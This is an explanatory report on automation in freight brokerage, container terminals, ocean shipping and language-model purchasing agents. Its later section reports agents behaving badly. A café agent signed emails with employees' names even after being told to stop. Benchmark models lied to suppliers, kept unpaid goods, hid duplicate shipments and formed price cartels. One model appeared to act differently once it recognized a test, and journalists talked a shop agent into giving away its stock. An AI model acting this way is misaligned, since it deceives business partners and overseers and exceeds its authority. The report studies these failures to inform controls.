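Convoy's app worked best when shippers and carriers entered their requests in a standard form. Language-model agents can also read emails and make phone calls, so an older broker can automate work without persuading its customers to change their habits.

C.H. Robinson says it has hundreds of agents that have performed millions of shipping tasks. It discloses how fast they work but not what share of the work they do. An agent that answers in 32 seconds might handle 20% of quote requests or 95%. ITLN's *C.H. Robinson deploys AI agents to accelerate global freight routing* (2026) reports that the company has since extended its agents to ocean and air freight, where they have produced more than 80,000 quotes in two to three minutes each. Without the total number of requests, readers can't calculate from that count what share the agents handle without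 human help.

Staffing figures are better evidence that the agents have replaced some human work. Trucking Dive reports that C.H. Robinson's average headcount fell from just over 14,500 to just under 13,000 in the year to the third quarter of 2025, while its truckload volume rose 3%. The company also claims a productivity gain of more than 60% since the end of 2022. Ordinary cost-cutting or simpler procedures could explain some of that, and much of that period predates the current agents.

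Arun Rajan, C.H. Robinson's chief strategy and innovation officer, says the program isn't about "taking people out of the process". But the Reuters report in BNN Bloomberg's *C.H. Robinson to buy for US$5.8 billion in truck broking expansion* (2026) says the company cut its headcount as agents took over pricing shipments, coordinating pickups and deliveries, and monitoring cargo.

Most of the other survivors also combine software with conventional brokerage. *Digital Freight Brokerage After Convoy*, an article by the software vendor GoFreight, says Uber Freight, J.B. Hunt and Loadsmart kept automatic matching but made it part of broader businesses.

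### Pricing algorithms and competition

When many brokers let software set prices, the programs might compete harder or learn that undercutting one another is unprofitable. There is little direct evidence of either in trucking. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) simulates a related problem in which language-model agents choose carriers for shippers. Each agent ranks three carriers, and the platform offers the load to them in order until it finds one with room.

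In the simulation, carriers that win loads collect more ratings, which can bring them more business. But carriers that have to turn loads away raise their prices, which sends some business to other carriers. The simulation is useful for studying whether a few carriers end up with most of the freight. It can't show whether pricing algorithms learn to collude, because all its carriers follow a fixed pricing rule.

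Ownership may be a more immediate concern. Petersen said Flexport sold the Convoy platform partly because other brokers doubted that a competitor could run it neutrally. DAT doesn't have that conflict, but it now runs both the automatic matching and the load board where the unmatched loads go. In October 2026, C.H. Robinson agreed to buy RXO, another large truck broker, for $5.8 billion. If C.H. Robinson moves RXO's freight onto its own pricing system, its algorithms will set quotes for more of the market. The low barriers to entry that hurt Convoy should limit how much such a system can raise prices.

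### What a carrier agrees to

Most freight platforms let carriers browse the open loads and choose, according to *Posted Price versus Hybrid Mechanisms in Freight Transportation Marketplaces* (2021). Ride-hailing companies, by contrast, typically use software to match each passenger with a driver. A freight platform's app shows each load's origin, destination, distance, weight, times and price. On some platforms, including Uber Freight's at the time, a carrier could either book at the posted price or bid for more and wait for the platform to decide.

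The broker's quote to the shipper is therefore a delegated decision if no employee approves it, but the assignment of a truck usually isn't, because it takes effect only when a carrier agrees. This lets carriers ignore the $1,670 offer and wait for a better one when trucks are scarce. When freight is scarce, a small carrier with a truck payment due may feel it has to take whatever the app offers.

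The carrier judges whether the trip is worth the money. It has no reason to know whether the retailer needs the goods at that destination, so a well-paid load looks good even if the address is wrong. The broker also has to verify the carrier's identity, since thieves can accept loads too.

Even this consent could become automatic. Clementz wants loads to pass straight from the shipper's transportation management system into the Convoy platform. A large carrier could let its own software accept any load above a certain price per mile. The driver might then be the first person to look at the trip.

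## How automated are container terminals and ocean shipping?

About one in eleven of the world's main container terminals uses automated machines to move containers. More terminals use software to track containers or plan their moves, including terminals where people drive every crane and truck. Most container ships follow schedules that carriers draw up months ahead. When attacks and war made the Red Sea and the Strait of Hormuz too dangerous, people at the carriers decided where the ships would go, often within a day.

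### From ship to gate

Before a ship arrives, the terminal's planners reserve a stretch of quay for it and decide how many cranes will unload it. If each crane lifts 30 containers an hour, four cranes need 20 hours to unload 2,400 containers. A fifth crane would cut that to 16 hours but might leave the next ship one crane short. Planning software can compare such options for all the ships due that week.

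The terminal operating system does much the same job as a warehouse management system. It records where every container is and sends instructions to the people and machines that move them. This is a common division of the work at a large terminal:

| Step | What chooses | What carries it out |
|---|---|---|
| Where and when the ship docks | Planners, with software | The ship's crew |
| Which crane unloads which containers | Planners, with software | A crane operator |
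| Where the kettles go in the yard | Terminal operating system, under planners' rules | A driven or automated yard crane |
| Which vehicle carries them there | Terminal operating system | A driver or an automated vehicle |
| Whether a truck can enter or leave | Gate software, often with a clerk | The truck driver |

A container's place in the yard matters because containers are stacked on top of one another. Suppose trucks will collect one container each on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday. If Monday's container is at the bottom, the crane has to move the other two to reach it. If Monday's is on top and Wednesday's is at the bottom, the crane makes no extra moves. A simple stacking rule is never to put a container on top of one that leaves sooner. Terminals often don't know when a truck will come, so many ask truckers to book a time, which lets the software rearrange the stacks beforehand.

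### Automated machines and automated decisions

A terminal can automate its decisions without automating its machines. For example, software may choose a container's slot and display the number on a screen for a crane driver, who moves the container there. Conversely, an automated crane can work through a list of moves that a human planner wrote.

*Port Infrastructure* (2024), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, similarly separates "process automation", which optimizes, tracks or communicates container movements, from automated cargo-handling equipment. All ten of the largest US container ports had some process automation, but only four had automated equipment. Among ten large foreign ports, all had process automation and nine had automated equipment.

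These numbers make automation look more widespread than it is, because a port counts if just one of its terminals has the technology. Process automation also includes systems that only record a container's location. Software may therefore choose only a few of the container moves at some of the ten American ports.

Foreign ports had more automated machinery partly because they handle more cargo. One person GAO interviewed estimated that a terminal needs to handle at least 2.5 to 3 million TEU (20-foot container equivalents) to earn back the investment. Ports such as Singapore also transfer many containers directly from one ship to another, which is simpler than coordinating with trucks and trains.

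### What counts as an automated terminal

Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Automated Container Terminals, 2025* counts 76 terminals with automated machinery, or 9% of about 850 main terminals. They are larger than average and cover 14.7% of the total area. The count has three categories:

- Semi-automated terminals, of which there are 50, have automated stacking cranes in the yard.
- Fully automated terminals also have automated vehicles between the yard and the quay.
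- "Completely automated" terminals also have automated or remote-controlled cranes for unloading ships.

Even the last category can include a crane that a person moves with a joystick. Rodrigue's *Automated Container Terminals, Total Hectares, 2025* gives a slightly different total of 75 terminals: 49 semi-automated, 16 fully automated and 10 completely automated.

Other sources define these terms differently. In 2021, the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body linked to the OECD, counted 53 terminals with some automation but no fully automated ones, according to Hansa's *Case for port automation not entirely convincing* (2021). Freight News explains that no terminal had completely automated its quay cranes. CBS News, which requires only automated movement to and within the yard, counts three fully automated terminals in the United States, all in Los Angeles and Long Beach.

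The increase from 53 to 76 probably overstates the growth since 2021, because PortEconomics' *Container terminal automation* found 62 automated terminals that year. None of these counts measures the share of container moves completed without human intervention.

### Machines have been slower than expected

The International Transport Forum concluded that automated terminals are generally no more productive than conventional ones. A port's organization, specialization, location and size mattered more, according to Freight News. In 2023, GAO looked for later studies and data but didn't find enough to draw broad conclusions, so it relied mainly on interviews with 34 port authorities, terminal operators and other organizations.

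Most of them said automation could increase capacity and efficiency. But two terminal operators, one American and one foreign, said their automated equipment was still slower than conventional equipment after several years. Fog or rain can block a crane's sensors when a person in the cab might still see well enough to work. Automated equipment also needs human help in situations its programming doesn't cover.

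Automated cranes can stack containers closer together, so a terminal with no room to expand might handle more cargo even if each crane makes fewer moves per hour.

An older McKinsey survey found that automation cut terminals' operating costs by 15% to 35% but also reduced productivity by 7% to 15%. McKinsey estimated that a new automated terminal's operating costs had to be about 25% lower than a conventional terminal's to justify the investment, so the projects with smaller savings did not meet that threshold.

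*Container Terminal Automation*, from Port Economics, Management and Policy, reports a similar gap between expectations and results in a later survey, which 32 of the 62 automated terminals answered. Managers had expected too much improvement in the cost per container, the consistency of operations and the handling of very large ships. Safety and the ability to grow on limited land came closest to expectations. Because people who run automated terminals have a reason to defend them, the disappointments they report are more convincing than the successes.

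Process automation has a better reputation than automated cargo-handling equipment, though the evidence here is opinion rather than measurement. Most of GAO's interviewees said process automation had improved performance, and a few said automated gates had shortened truck visits. Gate systems can also use existing infrastructure. A few operators said automated cargo-handling equipment could take 10 to 20 years or more to pay for itself.

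### The dockworkers' contract

American terminals often need union agreement before they can automate. In October 2024, the International Longshoremen's Association struck for three days at East and Gulf Coast ports. The strike produced a wage deal but left automation unresolved, according to Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*.

The dispute was mainly about semi-automated yard cranes. In *The ILA's Fight Against Automation*, Daggett, the union's executive vice president, argued that these cranes already did 95% of their work without people. An operator stepped in only for the last six feet, when the container went onto a truck. Daggett asked how long it would be before employers automated the last six feet too, and said the cranes were no more productive than conventional ones.

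The employers' group, the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), replied that the cranes create jobs. Its *How Port Modernization Is Critical to Supporting the Future* (2024) describes a terminal that could handle 775,000 containers with traditional equipment. After the terminal installed the new cranes, its volume nearly doubled and its daily workforce rose from about 600 to nearly 1,200.

If those figures are right, the terminal needed about as much labor per container as before. That supports the employers' claim that the cranes let a port grow without more land, but it also fits the union's claim that the cranes don't make workers more productive. Total employment across ports may not have risen, because some of the extra cargo may have come from other ports.

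Studies of Los Angeles and Long Beach also seem to conflict. A study commissioned by the West Coast dockworkers' union concluded that automation at two terminals had eliminated nearly 5% of about 13,000 jobs, according to SupplyChainBrain. AJOT reports that a study for the employers found paid hours had risen by 31.5% at the two automated terminals, compared with 13.9% at the others. Both findings could be true if the automated terminals needed fewer workers per container but attracted more cargo.

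ILA members approved a new contract in February 2025 with nearly 99% in favor (ILA, 2025). It runs until September 30, 2030. USMX's *Master Contract* bans fully automated terminals and equipment but defines them as "devoid of human interaction", so the ban may not cover a machine with a small human role. The contract also bans remote-controlled cranes for loading and unloading ships.

New yard cranes can be remote-controlled, but a union operator must control their vertical and horizontal movement when they serve ships or trucks. When a terminal is serving both at once, it needs at least one operator per crane. Existing rail-mounted cranes can keep running as before. At a terminal in Bayonne, New Jersey, for example, employers could assign one worker to operate several cranes by video, according to Labor Notes.

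Employers must notify the union before they buy new technology, including software. Unless both sides agree that the technology is minor and won't affect jobs, local negotiators have 120 days to reach an agreement. If they fail, the dispute goes to a joint committee and then to an arbitrator, whose decision is final. The union can also demand an audit, and a terminal that has broken the rules must pay $10,000 a day. The union can therefore delay a project, but an arbitrator can approve it over the union's objections. In *Statement from USMX Chairman & CEO David F. Adam*, Adam (2025) welcomed the deal as one that would let employers modernize their ports.

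The contract protects the operator's control of the crane more clearly than it protects anyone's control over where a container goes. An operator can guide every movement of the crane and still put each container where the terminal operating system assigns it. She is no better able than a warehouse picker to notice that the kettles inside are going to the wrong city.

### Designing a network of ships

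Container lines run most of their ships on fixed routes, usually with weekly departures. The Gemini Cooperation between Maersk and Hapag-Lloyd planned 26 main services plus regional shuttles, according to DHL's *Container shipping keep calm and carry on*.

To design such a network, a carrier chooses which ports each service visits and in what order (the rotation), which ships to use, and how each customer's cargo will travel. A container may change ships, so the carrier can't plan each service separately.

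Let y(s) be 1 if the carrier runs service s and 0 if it doesn't. A service is a rotation with a particular type of ship, which costs c(s) per week and needs n(s) ships. Let x(p) be the number of containers that travel along path p each week, and m(p) the revenue from each one minus the cost of handling it. The carrier then maximizes

sum of m(p) × x(p) over all paths − sum of c(s) × y(s) over all services,

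subject to three main constraints:

- The containers on all the paths between two ports can't exceed the demand between them.
- The containers on any leg of service s can't exceed u(s) × y(s), where u(s) is the ship's capacity.
- For each type of ship, the sum of n(s) × y(s) can't exceed the number of ships available.

The capacity constraint makes the problem hard because cargo can travel only on services the carrier runs, and the carrier wants to run a service only if enough cargo will use it. The number of possible rotations adds to the difficulty. Ten ports allow about 1.1 million rotations that visit each port at most once, and the carrier must also decide how to combine them.

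The test problems in LINER-LIB, a public collection, range from 12 ports in the Baltic to 197 ports worldwide. Published exact methods that choose the rotations have mostly been limited to problems near the small end of that range. For the largest problems, researchers use heuristics, which don't guarantee the best network.

Carriers also have less freedom than the formula implies, because customers plan around existing services. According to Maritimafrica's *Gemini network 2026*, after Gemini's first year the partners announced "targeted optimizations" from April 2026 rather than a new network.

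### Loading ships and returning empties

Once the carrier has assigned containers to a ship, a stowage planner decides where each one goes, usually with software that checks the plan against loading rules. Containers for the next port shouldn't be under those for a later one. Heavy containers should generally go low, refrigerated ones need a power socket, and some dangerous goods must stay apart. These rules can conflict, for example when the heaviest containers are also the first to come off. The ship's officers check the plan for stability before sailing.

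The carrier also has to return empty containers. Suppose it brings 1,000 full containers a week from Asia to Britain but finds only 600 loads for the return trip. It has to send back 400 empties a week, or Asian exporters will eventually run short. Software can calculate the cheapest way to move them, much as it chooses routes for full ones, but it also needs a forecast of how many each port will need.

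Longer voyages tie up both ships and containers. A weekly service with a 12-week round trip needs 12 ships, or 14 if a detour adds two weeks. If the detour adds a week in each direction, the carrier in the example will also have 2,000 more containers at sea at any moment.

### People turned the ships around

In late 2023, the Houthi movement in Yemen began attacking ships near the southern entrance to the Red Sea, on the way to the Suez Canal. The 2026 war on Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route into the Persian Gulf. Maersk suspended voyages through both waterways, showing how quickly a carrier can change course. The dates come from The Star's *Maersk to pause all container shipments through the Red Sea* (2023), gCaptain's *Maersk Suspends Red Sea Voyages for Foreseeable Future* and Al-Monitor's *Maersk suspends vessel transit through Strait Hormuz* (2026).

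| Event | Maersk's response | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Near miss involving a Maersk ship, December 14, 2023 | Ships heading for the Red Sea pause | 1 day |
| Missile attack, December 30, 2023 | All ships go around Africa | 6 days |
| Iran declares Hormuz closed, February 28, 2026 | Hormuz crossings stop; future Suez sailings pause | 1 day |

Maersk's statements don't identify who made these decisions, but Hapag-Lloyd's are clearer. *Hapag-Lloyd to Reroute Ships Due to Red Sea Safety Concerns* (Amann and Pasquini, 2023) reports that the company decided to reroute several ships after a crisis meeting. Its crisis committee met again on January 2, 2024 and extended the diversion by a week, according to ENGINE's *Hapag-Lloyd extends Red Sea diversion until 9 January* (2024).

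Ship-charter contracts may also give this decision to people. According to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, two standard war-risk clauses let the shipowner or captain reroute a ship if they judge in good faith, from evidence, that there is a real likelihood of danger. A risk program could supply some of that evidence, but the clauses refer to the owner's or captain's judgment.

Longer-term routing decisions took months. S&P Global's *Maersk rules out Suez Canal routings for Gemini launch* (2024) reports that in October 2024, Maersk and Hapag-Lloyd chose the route around Africa for a network launching the following February, because customers needed to plan their shipments. A Maersk executive warned that an eventual return to Suez would bring "havoc" to schedules. JCtrans' *Hapag-Lloyd plans to return to the Red Sea market* (2025) reports that Hapag-Lloyd had a plan ready for that return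 by November 2025. Hapag-Lloyd (2026) scheduled one service's eastbound sailings through the Red Sea from February 3, less than four weeks before the war with Iran began.

The carriers' announcements don't describe the software they used after changing course, but the carriers would have had to recalculate much more than the ships' routes. A ship that arrives ten days late misses its place at the quay, and its containers miss their connecting ships. Planners then need new berth, crane and stowage plans, and the empty containers the ship was due to collect pile up in port. DHL's *Container shipping turned upside down by Red Sea crisis* (2024) reports that the diversions caused problems with networks and container positions. The diversions also increased demand for ships. The shipping association BIMCO estimated in June 2026 that a return to normal routing through Suez would reduce that demand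 by around 10%, according to MarineLink's *Markets* (2026).

Rerouting couldn't help the ships already inside the Gulf. CMA CGM, the third-largest container line, had 14 there when the war began (MarineLink, *CMA CGM Chief*, 2026). By June, it was carrying about a third as many containers to the Gulf as before the war, using roads and railways from more distant ports. Hapag-Lloyd's last ships left the region in June, after four months (ntv, *Alle verbliebenen Hapag-Lloyd-Schiffe verlassen Krisenregion*, 2026). In September, Maersk and Hapag-Lloyd moved four more services back to Suez despite continuing risks (Schuler, *Maersk, Hapag-Lloyd Accelerate Return to Suez Despite Red Sea Risks*, 2026).

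Maersk asked customers with cargo already on its way to the Gulf whether to store it at a port along the way, return it to its origin or send it to a new destination, according to *Maersk Warns of Prolonged Hormuz Shutdown as Shipping Costs Surge* (Schuler, 2026). Maersk could reroute a ship without knowing who needed the goods on board, but it needed that information to choose a new destination for the goods.

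## What do language-model agents decide in supply chains?

The best-documented work of language-model agents in supply chains is clerical. They clear packages through customs and answer quote requests at freight brokers. There is much less evidence on whether they can buy stock reliably, and it comes mostly from simulations and a few tiny shops. In these settings, agents have beaten student teams on average, but they have also placed erratic orders and lied to suppliers.

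An agent can prepare the data for a solver and act on the resulting plan, two jobs otherwise left to people. It is a language model running in a loop. The model receives a goal, a message and a list of tools, such as "look up a shipment" or "book a carrier", which may include a solver. It writes a request to use one of the tools, an ordinary program carries out the request, and the model reads the result and chooses the next step. Nobody scripts the steps in advance, so an agent can handle an email in an unfamiliar format, but it may also handle the same email differently on different days.

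### One late shipment

Suppose 400 kettles are waiting at a supplier's warehouse on Tuesday morning and are due in Bristol on Thursday. The carrier emails that its truck has broken down and the kettles will arrive on Monday instead. The agent finds the shipment number in the email and looks up Bristol's stock, which is 90 kettles. Bristol sells 40 a day, so it would run out on Thursday and lose 150 sales by Monday. At $6 of profit each, the delay would cost $900. Another carrier can still deliver by Thursday morning for an extra $500, so the agent books it.

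| Step | Permission the agent needs | Where the firm can require approval |
|---|---|---|
| Read the carrier's email | Read the shared inbox | Rarely useful |
| Look up the order and the stock | Read the transportation and warehouse systems | Rarely useful |
| Ask other carriers for prices | Send email outside the firm | For carriers not on an approved list |
| Book the new carrier | Commit money | Above a spending limit |
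| Cancel the first carrier | Change an existing booking | If canceling costs money |
| Move the delivery appointment | Edit the warehouse's schedule | If another delivery has to move |

If the spending limit is $1,000, the agent rebooks the kettles before anyone knows they were late. If the limit is $100, a planner has to approve the booking, but she relies on the stock figure and the reading of the email that the agent supplied. She can easily check the subtraction, but she can check the facts only by looking them up again.

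Agents also tend to have broader permissions than their task requires. An agent that can edit a booking's delivery date can often edit its address too, unless the firm locks that field.

The closest commercial equivalent may be the "control tower" that UPS is deploying with customers. UPS says the system works across several carriers, "flagging, prioritizing and helping resolve disruptions". That description leaves unclear whether the software or the customer makes the new booking.

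### Customs clearance at UPS

In March 2025, UPS cleared about 21% of 13,000 daily US-bound packages through customs without manual intervention, and in September it cleared 90% of 112,000, according to company figures reported by Supply Chain Dive. The volume jumped because the United States ended duty-free entry for goods worth $800 or less on August 29. Both figures count only packages that required dutiable clearance, according to PYMNTS's *UPS Automates 90% of Daily Customs Clearances With AI Agents*.

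These touchless shares imply that the number of packages needing manual work rose only slightly, from about 10,300 a day to 11,200. The automation handled the surge but did not reduce the existing manual work.

It's harder to say how much of this the agents did. On an earnings call that AlphaStreet transcribed, chief executive Carol Tomé said that UPS had upgraded its shipping systems to capture the extra data US customs required, and that adding agentic AI to its brokerage had streamlined formal entries. UPS has not separated the two effects. Better data alone could have helped a lot, because a conventional program can fill in a customs form if the sender has already supplied the product code, value and country of origin. An agent is more useful when the sender has given only a vague description, such as "kitchen item, gift".

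The 21% best indicates what the older automation could do, because Tomé presented the agents as a response to the later surge. The newly dutiable packages may also have been simpler than the old ones. But if UPS had still cleared only 21% of the original 13,000, it would have needed to clear 99% of the other 99,000 to reach 90% overall, so the improvement probably extended to the older kinds of package.

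Tomé also said that AI digitally processes more than 90% of UPS's cross-border transactions (Digital Commerce 360, 2025). A person can still review a transaction after software has processed it. A package can also clear without manual work but have the wrong product code or duty, so these figures measure speed and labor better than accuracy.

### Amazon sells its planning methods

On April 28, 2026, Amazon's cloud arm released Connect Decisions, which uses Amazon's supply-chain models to help other companies forecast demand and manage disruptions, according to GeekWire. Its agents, called "teammates", use more than 25 specialized planning tools. They combine demand signals into one consensus forecast and draw up supply plans that stay within the customer's constraints, says AWS (2026). As in the late-shipment example, a language model chooses among conventional programs that do the calculations.

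Connect Decisions seems mainly to advise. AWS's *Amazon Connect Decisions* says the agents work alongside the customer's staff and follow its procedures and rules, and TechRepublic's *AWS Expands Amazon Connect Into AI Tools* (2026) describes people as still in control. But the product page also says the agents "resolve issues", which could mean anything from suggesting a transfer to ordering one. Ozgur Dogan, who runs AWS Supply Chain, told Supply Chain Dive that the aim was to make decisions in hours instead of days.

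So Amazon is selling other firms a more cautious arrangement than the one it uses itself. That fits the surveys in which most leaders wanted AI to recommend and people to decide. The caution is also sensible, because Amazon ran trials for years before it removed the buyers, whereas *AWS Unveils Agentic AI Supply Chain Tool Amazon Connect Decisions* (Onat, 2026) reports only just over ten early customers, the first of whom started in late 2025.

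### The beer game

Researchers have used the beer distribution game, a teaching exercise from the 1960s, to see how agents order when nobody checks them. The four players are a retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Each week, the factory decides only how much to brew, and the others decide only how much to order from the next firm up the chain. Shipments take about two weeks. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, and the players can't talk to each other. They pay for the stock they hold and for orders they can't yet fill, and they try to minimize the team's total cost.

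Teams usually produce the bullwhip effect, in which small changes in customer demand cause larger and larger swings in orders farther up the chain. Formally, the effect occurs when the variance of the orders a firm places is greater than the variance of the orders it receives.

Suppose each firm wants total inventory equal to two weeks of sales, and sales have been 4 units a week, so each has a target of 8. Customers start buying 8 a week. The retailer orders 16 units, 8 to replace what it sold and 8 to reach its new inventory target. The wholesaler assumes it will now sell 16 a week, raises its target to 32 and orders 16 + 24 = 40. By the same reasoning, the distributor orders 112 and the factory brews 328, although customers are buying only 4 more than before. A week later the retailer orders only 8, and the wholesaler has so much stock that it orders nothing.

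In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) replaced all four players in the 25-week game with copies of one language model. They ran the game 30 times with each model, always with the same customer demand.

| Agents | Average cost | Highest cost in 30 runs | Standard deviation, as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
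| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B, trained on the game | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

The human benchmark was more than 100 Georgia Tech students who played under the same conditions. Without any special help, GPT-5 mini's costs were 33% lower than the students' and Qwen's were 77% lower. These percentages are approximate at best, because the students' average cost works out to about 5,900 from the first and about 6,900 from the second.

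The agents were also seriously inconsistent, which the averages don't show. Even when customers bought exactly 4 units every week, the agents' orders differed from run to run, and the differences grew over time and toward the factory. Long and colleagues call this "agent bullwhip". Asking the model 10 or 100 times and using its most common answer didn't help, because it kept making the same mistakes, such as overreacting to a backlog or neglecting beer already on the way.

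A hard budget for each agent, similar to a spending limit on a purchase order, worked better, cutting costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama. Telling every agent what customers were buying also helped. But sharing stock data often made the bullwhip effect worse among agents, whereas it reduced the effect in the human experiment described in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025).

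Other models may order more steadily than those in Long and colleagues' table, which are small by late-2026 standards. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) also found a bullwhip effect in teams of language models, but the teams' orders varied much less than people's.

For a firm deciding whether to use such agents, the human benchmark is a bigger problem than the models' size. Long and colleagues cite research showing that managers play the beer game about as well as students, but a real firm would be choosing between an agent and a replenishment program. An agent that used the base-stock rule as a tool would at least account for beer that had been ordered but not yet delivered.

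### Agents that run a shop

In Project Vend, the AI company Anthropic and the testing firm Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small shop. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) says that in the first phase the model could find suppliers, set prices and manage stock, but lost money through mistakes and discounts that customers exploited. The second phase went better, but the team had changed the model, instructions, tools and staff roles together, so nobody knows which change helped.

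*The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that journalists talked an agent running a similar shop in The Wall Street Journal's newsroom into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock. A purchasing agent has the same weakness if a supplier's email can persuade it to change a price or an address. A solver can't be persuaded this way, although it can still receive a wrong number.

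Andon Labs has since put an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, in charge of a café in Stockholm. AP (2026) reported that the café took in more than $5,700 in its first weeks but had less than $5,000 of its budget left. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's account that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas noticed these orders because they had to find space to store them.

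Mona also signed emails to the alcohol licensing department with an employee's name. After Andon Labs told it to stop, it did so again with a different colleague's name, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. This is a good reason to limit an agent by withholding permissions rather than giving it instructions.

### Vending-Bench

Andon Labs also tests models in a simulated vending-machine business. Petersson's (2025) *Vending-Bench*, which describes the original version, reports that every model had some runs in which it forgot orders, misread delivery schedules or got stuck in "meltdown" loops. In the current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs the business for a simulated year. It finds suppliers online, negotiates with them by email and moves deliveries from storage to the machine. Suppliers may overcharge, deliver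 late or go out of business.

According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, though this figure is not a human player's score.

| Model | Average balance after a year, September 2026 | Share of the human estimate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 25% |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 23% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 18% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 17% |
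| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 15% |

The newer models' typical failures involve dishonesty more than forgetfulness. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told another supplier it paid $1.00. The supplier then matched that price. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never paid for. Grok 4.7 recorded in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning showed that it had made the number up.

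Models didn't need to be dishonest to score well. GPT-6 Astra came first and, according to Andon Labs, never lied. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that in an earlier competition between models, Claude Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds over six runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won.

### From a vending machine to a purchasing department

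The simulation probably exaggerates how often a company's purchasing agent would lie. Under its instructions, only the model's final bank balance counts, while a real buyer has contracts, auditors and suppliers it will need again next year. Some models also recognize that they are in a test. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 recalled details from the paper about the benchmark and treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a possible setup. The model placed small orders, missed out on wholesale prices and came 12th. Its score may be a poor guide to how it would buy for a real shop.

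Tests with real money avoid that problem but have been very short. In late November, Andon Labs gave three leading models $1,000 for each of 15 online businesses. All 15 had lost money after 77 hours, according to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with an average loss of $89 and no sales. Claude Fable 5.2's five businesses made 11 sales but lost about $203 each, based on figures in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*. Few new businesses make a profit in three days, and finding customers is a different skill from restocking a warehouse.

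These experiments are more useful for identifying kinds of error than for predicting how often they will happen. Checking Mona's purchases against the products the café actually uses would have caught them, whereas a price check would stop few of them, since the eggs, for example, were presumably normally priced. Grok's hidden duplicates suggest that the agent that places orders shouldn't also be the only one recording what arrives. The beer game results suggest letting a formula set the quantity while the agent handles the emails.

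### One model, many buyers

In the beer game, all four firms used the same model, and firms in real supply chains could come to do the same. Different planners make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. But if ten retailers' agents run on one model and read the same report of a kettle shortage, they may all order extra stock the same morning. The manufacturer then sees a surge in orders, although customers are buying no more kettles than before.

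A firm may not know that it shares a model with its suppliers. AWS sells both Connect Decisions and managed agents powered by OpenAI, according to Constellation Research's *AWS launches Amazon Quick, Connect family of business apps, OpenAI managed agents* (2026). Two products with different names can therefore depend on the same cloud company or the same model. Dogan said that when a planner takes an action, Connect Decisions learns from it and "spreads [it] to everyone". He may have meant everyone at that planner's company, but if he meant every customer, one planner's bad habit could spread to other companies. There seem to be no public figures on how many firms depend on any one model for purchasing.

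Model updates are a more immediate form of dependence. When a firm accepts an update, its purchasing agent behaves differently, and so do the agents of every other firm that uses the same model. For example, Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Vending-Bench competitions. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, but it earned less money. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-5.5 quoted real prices to suppliers, while GPT-6 Sol made them up.

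## How soon do firms notice that goods have gone to the wrong place?

Firms can take hours or months to notice that goods have gone to the wrong place. A broker who watches a genuine location signal may see a truck leave its route the same evening. But in a well-documented theft of two truckloads of tequila, the owner was still expecting a delivery five days after it was due. Errors in stock records can last until someone counts the items on the shelf. In the planning failures at Nike and Target Canada, staff knew about the problems long before the companies had dealt with the consequences. No public dataset seems to measure this delay directly.

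### Seven controls

Many of the checks on a shipment are forms of reconciliation, which means comparing independent records of one transaction to find mismatches. They could raise an alarm in roughly this order:

| Control | Who checks | How often | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking | Broker's or carrier's staff, with software | Every few minutes, for loads that have it | Whether the location is genuine or the destination correct |
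| Delivery appointment | Receiving warehouse | Once per load | Why a truck is late |
| Proof of delivery | Carrier's and broker's billing staff | Once per load | Whether the right business signed |
| Receiving scan | Warehouse clerk | Once per pallet or carton | Goods missing from a sealed carton |
| Matching of order, receipt and invoice | Accounts software, with staff for mismatches | When the invoice arrives, often weeks later | A mistake in the order itself |
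| Stock count | Store or warehouse staff | Daily to yearly, depending on the product | When or where the goods disappeared |
| Audit | Internal or outside auditors | Usually yearly, on a sample | Most individual shipments |

Suppose a retailer orders 2,000 kettles at $20 each and is invoiced for all of them, but the warehouse has recorded no receipt. The accounts software holds the $40,000 payment, and someone asks where the kettles are. Firms often let small differences through so that staff don't have to chase every damaged carton. With a 2% tolerance, 40 kettles can disappear from each truckload of 2,000 without holding up a payment, which adds up to a full truckload after 50 deliveries.

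Lemm (2025), an executive at the trucking company IMC Logistics, told a US Senate committee that some thieves steal small amounts over long periods because it takes much longer for anyone to notice.

### One truckload due on Monday

Suppose a supplier loads 2,000 kettles at 4 p.m. on Friday for delivery to Bristol at 8 a.m. on Monday. The supplier's invoice arrives ten days after the delivery is due. A thief could divert the truck on Friday evening, someone could remove 200 kettles on the way and alter the papers to hide it, or the purchase order could name Leeds by mistake.

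| Control | Earliest alarm | Whole load diverted | 200 kettles removed | Order names Leeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking | Friday evening | Yes, if the location is genuine | Perhaps an unexplained stop | No |
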